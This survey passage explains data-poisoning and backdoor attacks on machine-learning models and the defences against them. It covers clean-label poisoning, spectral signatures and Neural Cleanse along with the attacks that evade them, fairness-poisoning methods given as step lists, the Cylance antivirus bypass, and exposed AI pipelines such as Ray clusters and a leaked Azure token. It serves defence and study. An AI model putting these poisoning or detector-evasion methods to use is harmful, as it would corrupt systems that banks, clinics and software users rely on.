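A person who checks the BadNets training data can still find the attack, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) designed poisoned images that pass this check. The attacker can place the images where a victim will collect them, perhaps on a public website, and the victim's staff then label them correctly. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because it has no trigger and makes the network misclassify one particular image.

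The attacker starts with a target image t, say of a fish, and a base image b from another class, say of a dog. The aim is to make the trained network call the fish a dog. The attacker looks for a poisoned image p that looks like the dog to a person but like the fish to the network:

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β × ‖x − b‖²

The function f gives the network's internal representation of an image, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes. The first term brings the poisoned image close to the fish in that representation. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two. A labeller sees a dog and labels the image "dog". During training the network has to put this image on the dog side of its boundary, and because the fish has almost the same representation, it usually ends up on that side too.

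Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on a victim who retrains only the last layer of a public network. The training set had 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target image, the network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other images was 99.5% without the poisoned image and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points with it, and by 0.4 at most. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task.

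The score was perfect partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to learn, so it could fit them all, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warned that an attacker can't generally expect 100%. The attacker also has to know the network's parameters, although not the rest of the training data. An attacker could plausibly know the parameters when victims build on the same few public networks.

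When the victim retrained all the layers, an attack with one poisoned image failed. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned image's representation moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisoned images from 50 different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the target from all 50. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, these 50 images made up 0.1% of the 50,000 training images and caused the network to classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. Aeroplanes that the network already had difficulty classifying were easier targets. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes.

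Checking the labels would not reveal this attack, because all the labels are correct. Careful inspection of the images could reveal the overlay, which becomes noticeable at 50% opacity, but Shafahi and colleagues thought that an unsuspecting labeller would pass most images at 30%. The RONI defence for spam filters, which discards examples that reduce accuracy, would detect little, because the poisoned images barely reduce overall accuracy.

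The networks in these tests started from pretrained parameters. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks that the victim trains from random starting values. The attack returns to the two-level problem that Biggio and colleagues had solved for support vector machines, and that researchers had thought impractical to solve for deep networks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes poison that also works on networks the attacker has not seen.

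### Spectral signatures

A defender who can't rely on accuracy or labels has to look for some other sign of poisoning. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no defence can find one without assumptions about the data or the attack. A pattern that always occurs with one label could equally be a trigger or a genuine feature of the class.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal representation. A network trained on BadNets-style data has to strengthen the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone decides the label. In the late layers, the images with the trigger should therefore form a group of their own inside the class whose label they carry. The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and then proceeds as follows:

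1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class, R̄.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is large if the example lies far out along v in either direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed limit.
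7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

The poisoned group pulls the direction v towards itself if it is large enough and far enough away. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled cars to the cats, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. They also proved a condition under which the method must work. If σ² limits the variance of both groups in every direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class, the distance between the two group averages has to satisfy

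distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

To guarantee detection, the proof requires a distance of at least 11σ at a poisoned share of 5% and at least 24σ at 1%. The required distance grows as the poisoned share shrinks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, equal to 5% or 10% of that class. In the main results, the attack succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time before the defence. After removal and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. In most runs, no more than ten poisoned images remained. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to install the backdoor again. The defence also discards many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images,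 it removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. Accuracy still stayed at 92–93%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary pictures differ from one another far more than a small mark changes them.

According to *PiDAn* (2022), *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced an attack that removes the separation between poisoned and genuine representations. The attacker trains a second network to tell the two apart and adds a term to the main network's training that makes them hard to distinguish. This requires control of the training run, whereas Tran and colleagues had assumed that the defender trains the network.

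In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images carry no visible trigger and no false label. The paper tested a defence by adding 100 of these images to a class of about 800 and specifying which class to search. The defence flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images probably lay nearer the middle of the class than genuine ones did.

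Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that the separation exists for a wide range of earlier attacks, then designed attacks without it. In these attacks, the attacker needs to control only the data. The attacks add examples that weaken the link between trigger and label, and vary the trigger so that the poisoned images don't form one tight group. Researchers still build on spectral signatures, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does for models that process program code. In its tests, attacks on such models succeeded every time when 1% of examples were poisoned.

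### Neural Cleanse

Spectral signatures require the training data, which a customer who receives a finished network may never see. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presented a defence that needs only the network and some correctly labelled clean examples. It relies on the trigger being a shortcut to the attacker's chosen label. Making a network without a backdoor classify pictures of many different signs as "speed limit" requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor for that label, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

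The first step is to pick a class and search for the smallest patch that sends clean images of every other class to it. The search uses a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and minimises

L(target class, output for images with the patch) + λ × |m|

L is the loss, which is small when the network answers with the target class, and |m| is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels that the patch replaces. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of images. The defender then repeats the search for every other class and finally checks whether any patch is unusually small:

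anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. If the patches for ten classes have sizes of 12, 50, 55, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 65 and 70 pixels, the median is 59 and the MAD is 4.5. The smallest patch has an index of 7.0, far above the threshold of 2, so the defender concludes that its class has a backdoor. The 50-pixel patch has an index of 1.3, which is below the threshold.

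Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks had indexes below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face network and one class in another. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours when the search abandoned unpromising classes early. The recovered patches only approximated the triggers. In one face network, the patch was less than a third of the trigger's size because the network had learned to respond to only part of the trigger.

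The recovered patch also helps repair the network. Wang and colleagues put it on a fifth of a small set of clean training images, kept the correct labels and trained the network briefly on the set. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to below 7% in every network, while accuracy on clean images dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. The same brief training without the patch left the success rate at 93% or higher in the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors. A customer therefore can't rely on brief extra training on clean data to remove a backdoor. Researchers later studied separately whether this also holds for language models.

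The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch, that it works on images from every class, and that only a few classes have one. In the example above, a patch of 48 pixels instead of 12 would have an index of 1.6 and escape detection. Wang and colleagues found that triggers in their traffic-sign network also escaped detection once they were larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. Detection became unreliable too when more than 8 of the 43 sign classes had their own triggers, because small patches were no longer unusual. Finding a trigger that works only on images from one class requires a separate search for each pair of classes, or 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on digits.

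Later attacks departed further from the assumptions. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, pointed out that a trigger can be a change of style across the whole image, so there is no small patch to find. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of 1.65 and 0.81 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, so Neural Cleanse classified both as clean. The backdoored networks in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) stayed below the threshold on three data sets. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the attacker changes the architecture, which Gu and colleagues had ruled out, and Neural Cleanse did not find the true trigger in any class.

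The designers of the last three attacks ran the defence themselves, and Neural Cleanse performs badly with the wrong settings, so their results are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. The results are consistent, however, with the limits that Wang, Yao and colleagues had found in their own method. Neural Cleanse also misses clean-label poisoning of a single image because the attacker has planted no trigger for it to reconstruct, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) explained when they proposed a separate defence against such poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues later proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors that do have a trigger cannot be found by any efficient test.

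## 2019–2022: Bias as the attacker's target

A model can acquire something like a trigger without any attacker. Photographs of skin lesions are a common example. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, a collection of their photographs will show rulers mainly next to cancers. Suppose the collection has 500 photographs of cancers, 400 of which include a ruler, and 500 of harmless moles, 50 of which do. A model that used only the ruler would classify 850 of the 1,000 correctly. Researchers call this shortcut learning because the model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

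Test photographs from the same clinics would confirm the 85%. But the model would miss every cancer in photographs that patients take at home, without a ruler. A real network would probably combine the ruler with the lesion's colour and shape, so it would miss fewer of them.

Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it without access to the training data. A clinic that earns money from biopsies could put a ruler in every photograph. If the bank's loan model favours applicants who come through one broker, because the broker's earlier clients happened to repay well, the broker can sell introductions to applicants who are unlikely to repay. These are evasion attacks because the attacker changes only the input, but the weakness comes from the training data, and the owner has to correct it there.

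### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney company Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious programs past a Cylance antivirus product, which used a machine learning model to score files. According to Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the model relied heavily on the text inside a file and had a strong bias towards one video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious programs, the programs' scores changed enough for them to pass as harmless. This worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

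According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the bias made the model ignore malicious features whenever it also found the game's text. SC Media, a trade publication, attributed the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, a well-meant correction was given too much weight. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". The failures in the larger sample support Cylance's objection to the word "universal", but a method that works nine times out of ten is still serious.

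According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, Cylance made three changes. The company added controls against tampering to the component that reads files, made the model detect when some features had disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the text Skylight had used from working and to make similar methods harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the underlying problem, which it considered common to machine learning. Spammers had been adding harmless words to their messages to evade detection since at least 2004.

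### Poisoning a model to make it unfair

Skylight had to find a bias that was already there. In 2020 researchers began to test whether an attacker could create one to order. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, took the two-level problem from the earlier attacks on accuracy and gave the attacker a different loss to maximise. They wanted to lower the ratio

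D = P(favourable decision | unprivileged group) / P(favourable decision | privileged group)

Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 indicates unacceptable inequality. A bank that approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another has a ratio of 0.67 and fails the test.

The ratio changes in jumps as individual decisions change, so it gives little guidance on where to move a poisoned point. Solans and colleagues replaced it with a smoother quantity:

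(loss on the unprivileged group, with everyone labelled "favourable") + λ × (loss on the privileged group, with everyone labelled "unfavourable")

The labels in this formula need not match the true ones. The first term grows when the model rejects unprivileged people, and the second grows when it approves privileged people. The weight λ corrects for any difference in group size. The attacker creates poisoned records by adjusting mislabelled points step by step to increase this loss. The method resembles that of Biggio and colleagues, but it uses a different loss and keeps each value within the range found in the training data.

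Solans and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS data, the criminal histories of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts whether the police will rearrest a person within two years. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, it became steadily less fair as the share of poisoned data grew, while its accuracy changed less. An attacker who had only similar data and a substitute model also succeeded, but above about 20% poison the results became erratic, and accuracy sometimes fell enough for the owner to notice. An ordinary attack on accuracy had much less effect on fairness, so the unfairness was more than a by-product of a worse model.

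The poison was optimised against logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. It also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had only a limited effect on decision trees and random forests, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a test on artificial data, the attack did more harm when the groups already differed widely, so systems trained on biased data may be more vulnerable to attack.

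### The influence attack and the anchoring attack

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two further methods. Their influence attack adds a measure of unfairness to the usual measure of error:

L = error term + λ × (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ over all N people. Person i's distance from the decision boundary, d(xᵢ), is positive on the favourable side and negative on the other. The sum, divided by N, is the covariance between group membership and distance. If each group has one person at +1 and one at −1, the covariance is zero. If the advantaged pair moves to +2 and +1 and the disadvantaged pair to −2 and −1, it rises to 0.75. The attack mainly targets accuracy when λ is small and fairness when λ is large.

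The attacker then works as follows:

1. Pick one record with a favourable label from the advantaged group and one with an unfavourable label from the disadvantaged group.
2. Copy both until the copies reach the intended amount of poison.
3. Train a model on the clean and poisoned data together.
4. Estimate how small changes to the two records would affect L, and change them in the direction that raises it.
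5. If an anomaly detector would reject a changed record, move it to the nearest point that the detector accepts. Update the copies and return to step 3.

The anchoring attack needs no loss function and is much faster. The attacker picks a real person from the advantaged group who has an unfavourable label, then adds fabricated records of similar people from the same group with favourable labels. For the disadvantaged group, the attacker reverses the labels. The added records shift the decision boundary, which changes the predictions for the targets' neighbours. In the experiments, the distance between target and poison was zero, so the poisoned records were copies of real ones with the opposite label, apart from any adjustment to pass the anomaly detector. The attacker can choose targets at random or look for people with many similar neighbours to try to affect more of them.

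Mehrabi and colleagues tested both attacks on three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The tasks were to classify people as good or bad credit risks (German Credit), predict rearrest (COMPAS), and predict whether a person has ever used cocaine (Drug Consumption). The researchers measured poison as a fraction ε of the clean data, so poison makes up 9% of all examples when ε is 0.1 and 50% when ε is 1. The influence attack increased demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference more than any other method they tried. Increasing λ shifted the damage from accuracy to fairness, more clearly at 50% poison than at 9%. The anchoring attack usually harmed fairness more than the loss from Solans and colleagues did. However, Mehrabi's group had put that loss into its own optimisation procedure, so the test compares two losses rather than two complete attacks.

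Attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with its code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a paper with the same title, confirmed most of the claims. Their poster reported that both attacks harmed fairness, and that reversing the sign of λ turned the influence attack into a way of reducing bias already in the data. A third study, by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, has a negation sign in its title, which suggests that the replication failed.

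### The 2025 attack and the price in accuracy

*Adversarial Bias*, the November 2025 paper that also analysed naive Bayes classifiers, compares the anchoring attacks at a poison rate of 50% with its own method, the Proportional Fairness Attack. This method adds poison in batches, and before each batch it picks the group that would drive the two groups' scores further apart. In all the tests, the attacker prepared 100 candidate sets of poison and kept one. The table shows the effect on logistic regression, with the change in accuracy first and the change in demographic parity difference second, both in percentage points.

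| Attack at a 50% poison rate | German Credit | Drug Consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, set chosen for accuracy | +2.5 / −1.3 | −5.7 / +18.4 | −0.3 / +15.5 |
| Random anchoring, set chosen for unfairness | −6.5 / +37.2 | −14.5 / +38.5 | −13.4 / +60.8 |
| Anchoring on people with many neighbours | +1.0 / +3.0 | −8.8 / +21.8 | −2.8 / +19.5 |
| Proportional Fairness Attack | −23.5 / +78.2 | −24.4 / +78.7 | −28.1 / +76.8 |

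The first COMPAS result is the most troubling for a validator, because the gap between men and women widened by 15.5 points while accuracy fell by only 0.3. A validator who checked only accuracy would have passed that model. The small changes on German Credit mean little, because the test used 200 of the dataset's 1,000 records, so one point of accuracy is two people.

The Proportional Fairness Attack also works on decision trees, where anchoring does not. It widened the gap by 58 to 78 points, while the anchoring attacks changed it by between −14 and +3. Accuracy at this poison rate fell by between 4 and 42 points, depending on the model and the data, so the paper's own figures don't support its claim that the method maintains overall performance. The loss stayed below 15 points in only one of the twelve settings, and there the gap grew by only 11 points. A bank would be unlikely to release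 a loan model that it saw lose 25 points of accuracy. According to the paper, the balance between accuracy and the gap over the whole range of poison rates is often comparable to that of earlier attacks.

### Outvoting a small group

An outsider is unlikely to supply half of a training set, or even 9% of it, but much less poison may be enough if the attacker targets only a small group. Suppose the bank's file has 10,000 records, and 40 of them describe applicants so similar that the model treats them alike. Twenty-four of the 40 (60%) repaid, and the model approves everyone like them because more than half repaid. If an attacker adds nine invented applicants of the same kind who defaulted, the repayment rate falls to 24 out of 49, or 49%, and the model refuses the whole group.

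The poison rate is 0.09%. Approving all 40 real applicants was right for 24 of them, and refusing them all is right for 16. The model therefore makes eight more mistakes in 10,000 cases, and its accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points.

If r people in a group of m repaid, the attacker needs more than 2r − m invented defaults, which here means more than eight. A group of 4,000 with the same repayment rate would take 801, and a group of 40 in which 36 had repaid would take 33. Small groups close to the cut-off need the fewest. A real lender would require a repayment rate much higher than one half, so its most exposed customers would be those in groups just above that rate. A real model's prediction for the group would also depend on data from other applicants, which may make it harder to sway.

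*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studied this kind of attack on real data. It lies between indiscriminate and targeted poisoning because, as *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains, the attacker aims at a whole distribution of cases without knowing them individually. The attack needs no trigger, and its victims are ordinary people who submit ordinary data. Jagielski and colleagues judged an attack by its target damage, which is the rise in the error rate inside the targeted group, and its collateral damage, which is the rise outside it.

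The attacker can't see the training data or change existing records, but can add new ones and has a separate sample from the same population. In one version, the attacker picks a group by its recorded features, such as race, gender and education. In the other, the attacker trains a substitute network on the sample and sorts the cases into 100 clusters according to the network's internal representation. The attacker then adds cases from the chosen group to the training set, all with the same wrong label.

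The next table gives the results for clusters when the attacker added about as many records as each cluster already had. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters.

| Task | Poisoned records | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), large network | about 180 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace), large network | about 40 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
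| Income above $50,000 (UCI Adult), small network | about 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), large language network | about 135 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

The 40 faces were about 0.5% of the training set. These results are for the worst five clusters out of as many as 100, so the damage to a typical group would be smaller. Large networks were generally easier to attack than small ones, possibly because they learn more detailed rules for each group. When the attacker did not know the network's design, target damage on the photographs fell to about 16 points.

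Groups that the attacker picked by their features lost less accuracy than clusters did, but anti-discrimination law protects some of them. On the income data, accuracy for Black women whose education had ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the poison was twice the size of the group. On the faces, accuracy for one group of people listed as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. The loss was exactly 40 points at every amount of poison, which suggests that the test set contained only a few of them. The network's only input was pixels, so a bank can't assume that deleting the column for race or gender will prevent such an attack.

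Some groups are much easier for an attacker to harm than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that this still held on the income data under stronger attacks, including ones that can change features as well as labels.

Automatic filters protected some groups better than others. Jagielski and colleagues tried TRIM, which discards training records that the model fits badly, and SEVER, which discards those that pull the training too strongly in one direction. For one group of faces, TRIM reduced target damage from 48 points to zero and SEVER reduced it to 17. For another group, the damage was 24 points without a defence, 26 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER.

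Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some models are inherently vulnerable to the attack, namely those whose decisions about each group depend only on that group's records, as in nearest-neighbour methods. If n records fall into k groups, some attack that adds at most n/k points has a probability of more than one half of changing the model. For 10,000 records in 250 groups, that is at most 40 points. It is less certain whether neural networks behave like this, and in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that involve people. The researchers suggested a diverse validation set with carefully recorded group membership, which takes a good deal of work to collect.

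### Fairness constraints

A bank worried about unequal decisions might train its model under a fairness constraint, such as an equal opportunity difference of zero. Jagielski and colleagues mention concurrent 2020 work in which Chang and co-workers attacked models designed to meet such constraints. A fairness constraint therefore does not guarantee protection against poisoning, and there is reason to think it can help the attacker.

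Suppose the bank's file has 9,000 people in group A, of whom 6,000 repaid, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 500 repaid. The model can tell repayers from defaulters perfectly in both groups. An attacker adds 50 people to group B who look exactly like its defaulters but are recorded as having repaid. An ordinary model still rejects everyone who looks like this, because the 500 genuine defaulters outnumber the 50 additions. Under the constraint, the model can't do that, because it would approve all of A's recorded repayers but only 500 of the 550 in B, or 91%, and it has to close the gap between those rates.

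It could refuse 9% of A's repayers, which would add 545 errors on the training data. Approving everyone in B who looks like a defaulter would add only 450, because it would get 500 real cases wrong and the 50 invented ones right. Training therefore selects the second option, and the bank lends to 500 people who will default. Without the constraint, the attacker would have needed more than 500 invented records instead of 50. If the bank allowed a wider gap of ten percentage points, the 50 records would change nothing.

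### Monitoring by group

A bank that compares approval rates for men and women after each retraining would probably notice most of the strong attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and Drug Consumption, because they are designed to widen the gap between those rates. *Adversarial Bias* calls its attack stealthy only where nobody monitors the group under attack. Even with monitoring, an attacker can widen the gap without crossing a fixed alarm threshold. For example, if the approval rate for women is 95% of the rate for men, the attacker can lower that ratio to 81% without breaking the four-fifths rule.

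The 40 similar applicants are much harder to protect. They may share an occupation, a district and a type of contract, and ten attributes with four values each have more than a million combinations. A test set of 2,000 people would include about eight such applicants. Correct decisions among them would fall from about five to about three, which could easily be chance, but approvals would fall from eight to zero. The bank could detect this without repayment labels by running the old and new models on the same applicants and looking for clusters of changed decisions. It would still have to find out whether an attacker or a real change in repayment had caused the difference.

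The risk that the bias will be exposed does not deter every attacker. Mehrabi and colleagues mention one who wants a government agency's model to look unfair so that the agency loses credibility. This attacker succeeds if monitoring reveals the bias.

These attacks assume very different levels of access. The influence attack starts from the clean training data and calculates its loss on the test set. The attacker in *Adversarial Bias* also has the training data, and may double its size. Jagielski and colleagues assume much less, but even adding nine records to a bank's file is difficult for an outsider. A repayment record exists only after somebody has taken out a loan and repaid it or defaulted, so the attacker would need nine plausible identities and a lot of time. A data vendor could include the nine records in an ordinary delivery. Anyone with write access to the bank's data store could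 add them directly, and might well also be able to read the training and test data there.

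## 2023–2026: Machine-learning pipelines left open by poor configuration

Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers found AI storage accounts, databases and training clusters that anyone could access because their owners had either chosen an open setting or left one on by default. Read access alone exposes data, but an attacker needs write access to poison it.

Read access can lead to write access, though. A training job often fetches data from one service, records its progress in another and publishes the model to a third, and it needs a password or access key for each. Someone who can only read the job's files may find a key among them that lets them make changes on one of those services.

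| Fault | What an outsider may read | What an outsider may change |
|---|---|---|
| Storage permissions that are too broad | Every file in the account | Training data and models, if the permission includes writing |
| Credentials left in code | Whatever the credential opens | The same, if the credential permits changes |
| Model files that can run code | Files on the computer of anyone who opens the model | Data and models on that computer |
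| Downloads without a fixed version or checksum | Nothing | What the next user receives, if the outsider controls the source |
| Control panels and databases without a login | Jobs, records and stored keys | Data, code and models in training |
| Unrestricted learning from user feedback | Nothing | The next round of training data |
| Test environments with internet access | Whatever the tested model sends out | Web pages that the tested model reads |

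### Microsoft's storage link

In July 2020, a Microsoft researcher posted a download link for image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string that works as a key to storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The token's creator decides which files it opens, what its holder can do with them and when it expires.

The cloud-security company Wiz found the link in June 2023. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token gave its holder full control of the entire storage account, when read-only access to the models would have been enough. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link had exposed the backups and messages,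 but found no exposed customer data and no risk to its other internal services.

The token was originally due to expire on 5 October 2021. That should have prompted a review, but on 6 October somebody extended the token to 2051 instead. Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it, by which time the link had been public for almost three years. The company's own scanning system had detected the link, but Microsoft had wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm.

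An administrator looking at the account would have seen nothing unusual. Wiz explains that the user's browser creates this kind of token by signing it with the account's master key, so Azure keeps no list of the tokens, and the account still appears private. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the master key, which cancels every other token signed with it. Microsoft says the feature has no vulnerability and points out that owners can tie tokens for a single storage container to a stored policy and cancel them through it. Wiz recommends the same method for sharing files with outsiders. The two companies disagree about whether a product is at fault if it lets a user create an untracked token that lasts 30 years.

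Microsoft advises sharing as few files as possible, granting only the permissions the task requires and setting tokens to expire within an hour. A one-hour token would not work for a public download page. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account, which fits this case better because even a token with excessive permissions would then have exposed nothing private. Such a token would still have let outsiders overwrite the models, so the link also needed to be read-only.

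Wiz showed that the token permitted changes, so tampering was possible for almost three years. Neither company reported that anyone had altered a model, but the published evidence doesn't show whether anyone did. Microsoft described what outsiders could read but didn't mention the write permission or a comparison of the model files with clean copies.

The token was also a credential left in code. Programmers make the same mistake when they paste a password into a script and later share the script. The owner then has to cancel the credential, because the repository keeps earlier versions even after the line is deleted, and other people may have copied them. To prevent the mistake, programmers can keep credentials in a separate store that the script reads when it runs, and scan code for credentials before publishing it. GitHub already scanned public code for Azure links to sensitive files.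 After this case, Microsoft extended the scan to any SAS token that lasts too long or grants too much access.

### Model files that run code

The models behind Microsoft's link were in a format based on pickle, a standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the program that opens the file carries them out, even if they include running other code of any kind. Someone with the token could therefore have inserted malicious code into every model in the account. Wiz warned that this code would have infected everyone who trusted Microsoft's repository and opened the files.

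A format that stores only numbers and their arrangement removes this danger, but an attacker with write access could still change the parameters themselves. A backdoor in the parameters consists of ordinary numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code will not find it. Microsoft had published these models for others to use in their training code, and a backdoor can survive such reuse.

Users who must open a pickle file from an outside source can do so on an isolated computer that holds no credentials or private data. This limits what malicious code can reach, but any backdoor in the model remains when the model is moved to another computer.

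### Downloads that can change

A training script often requests a dataset or model by name and receives the publisher's current version. If an attacker takes over the publisher's account and replaces the file, the next run trains on the attacker's version without any change to the script. To prevent this, the user can specify a fixed version and record its hash. Changing even one label in the file changes the hash, so the script can check each download against the recorded hash and stop if they don't match.

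The recorded hash has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. If Microsoft had listed its models' hashes on the GitHub page, the storage token alone would not have let anyone change the hashes. A list in the same storage account would have been useless, because an intruder could have replaced it along with the models.

Even a correct hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, so it can't reveal poison that was already there. Fixing software at one version also stops the user from receiving security repairs. Emre Saglam of Anyscale, a company that maintains software for training clusters, warned customers about this in August 2026. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), he told them to look for outdated versions in lists of fixed dependencies, in the standard images they use to start new machines, and in long-running notebooks.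 Each fixed version therefore needs a date for review.

In 2024 the security company Oligo found publishers' access keys for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, on training clusters that intruders had already entered. Oligo's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that anyone holding these keys could add models and overwrite existing ones. Users who requested a model by name would have accepted an overwritten file unless they had fixed the version and checked the hash. Oligo described overwriting as possible but gave no example of a model that the intruders had replaced.

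### The missing login in Ray

The clusters were running Ray, free software that spreads AI work over many computers. Users control a cluster through a web dashboard and an interface that accepts any program as a job. Until November 2025 Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run any program on the cluster and read or change its data.

In late 2023 Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale. The company fixed four but declined to treat the fifth, the lack of a login, as a vulnerability or even a bug. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. In Anyscale's view, anyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code, so the owner must secure the network around the cluster to keep untrusted people out. Anyscale also feared that a login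 would give users false confidence, but it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login as a second layer of protection.

Bishop Fox (2023) advised users in the meantime to run clusters on isolated networks. Anyone who needed to reach the dashboard from outside could put it behind another program that required a login.

Many users did neither, and in March 2024 Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters, with the earliest signs of intrusion dating from September 2023. Most of the clusters it identified already contained programs for mining cryptocurrency or controlling the machine remotely. The intruders had copied files of scrambled passwords and could also access keys for databases, cloud accounts, payment services and OpenAI accounts. TechTarget reported that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. According to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds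 of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024), Anyscale acknowledged that Oligo had notified it of active attacks, and it had released a tool for checking whether a cluster is open to the internet.

Oligo warned that the intruders could have altered models during training. Their access certainly allowed it, but the evidence in Oligo's report concerns mining and stolen credentials. The report contains no example of altered training data or of a model that behaved differently afterwards.

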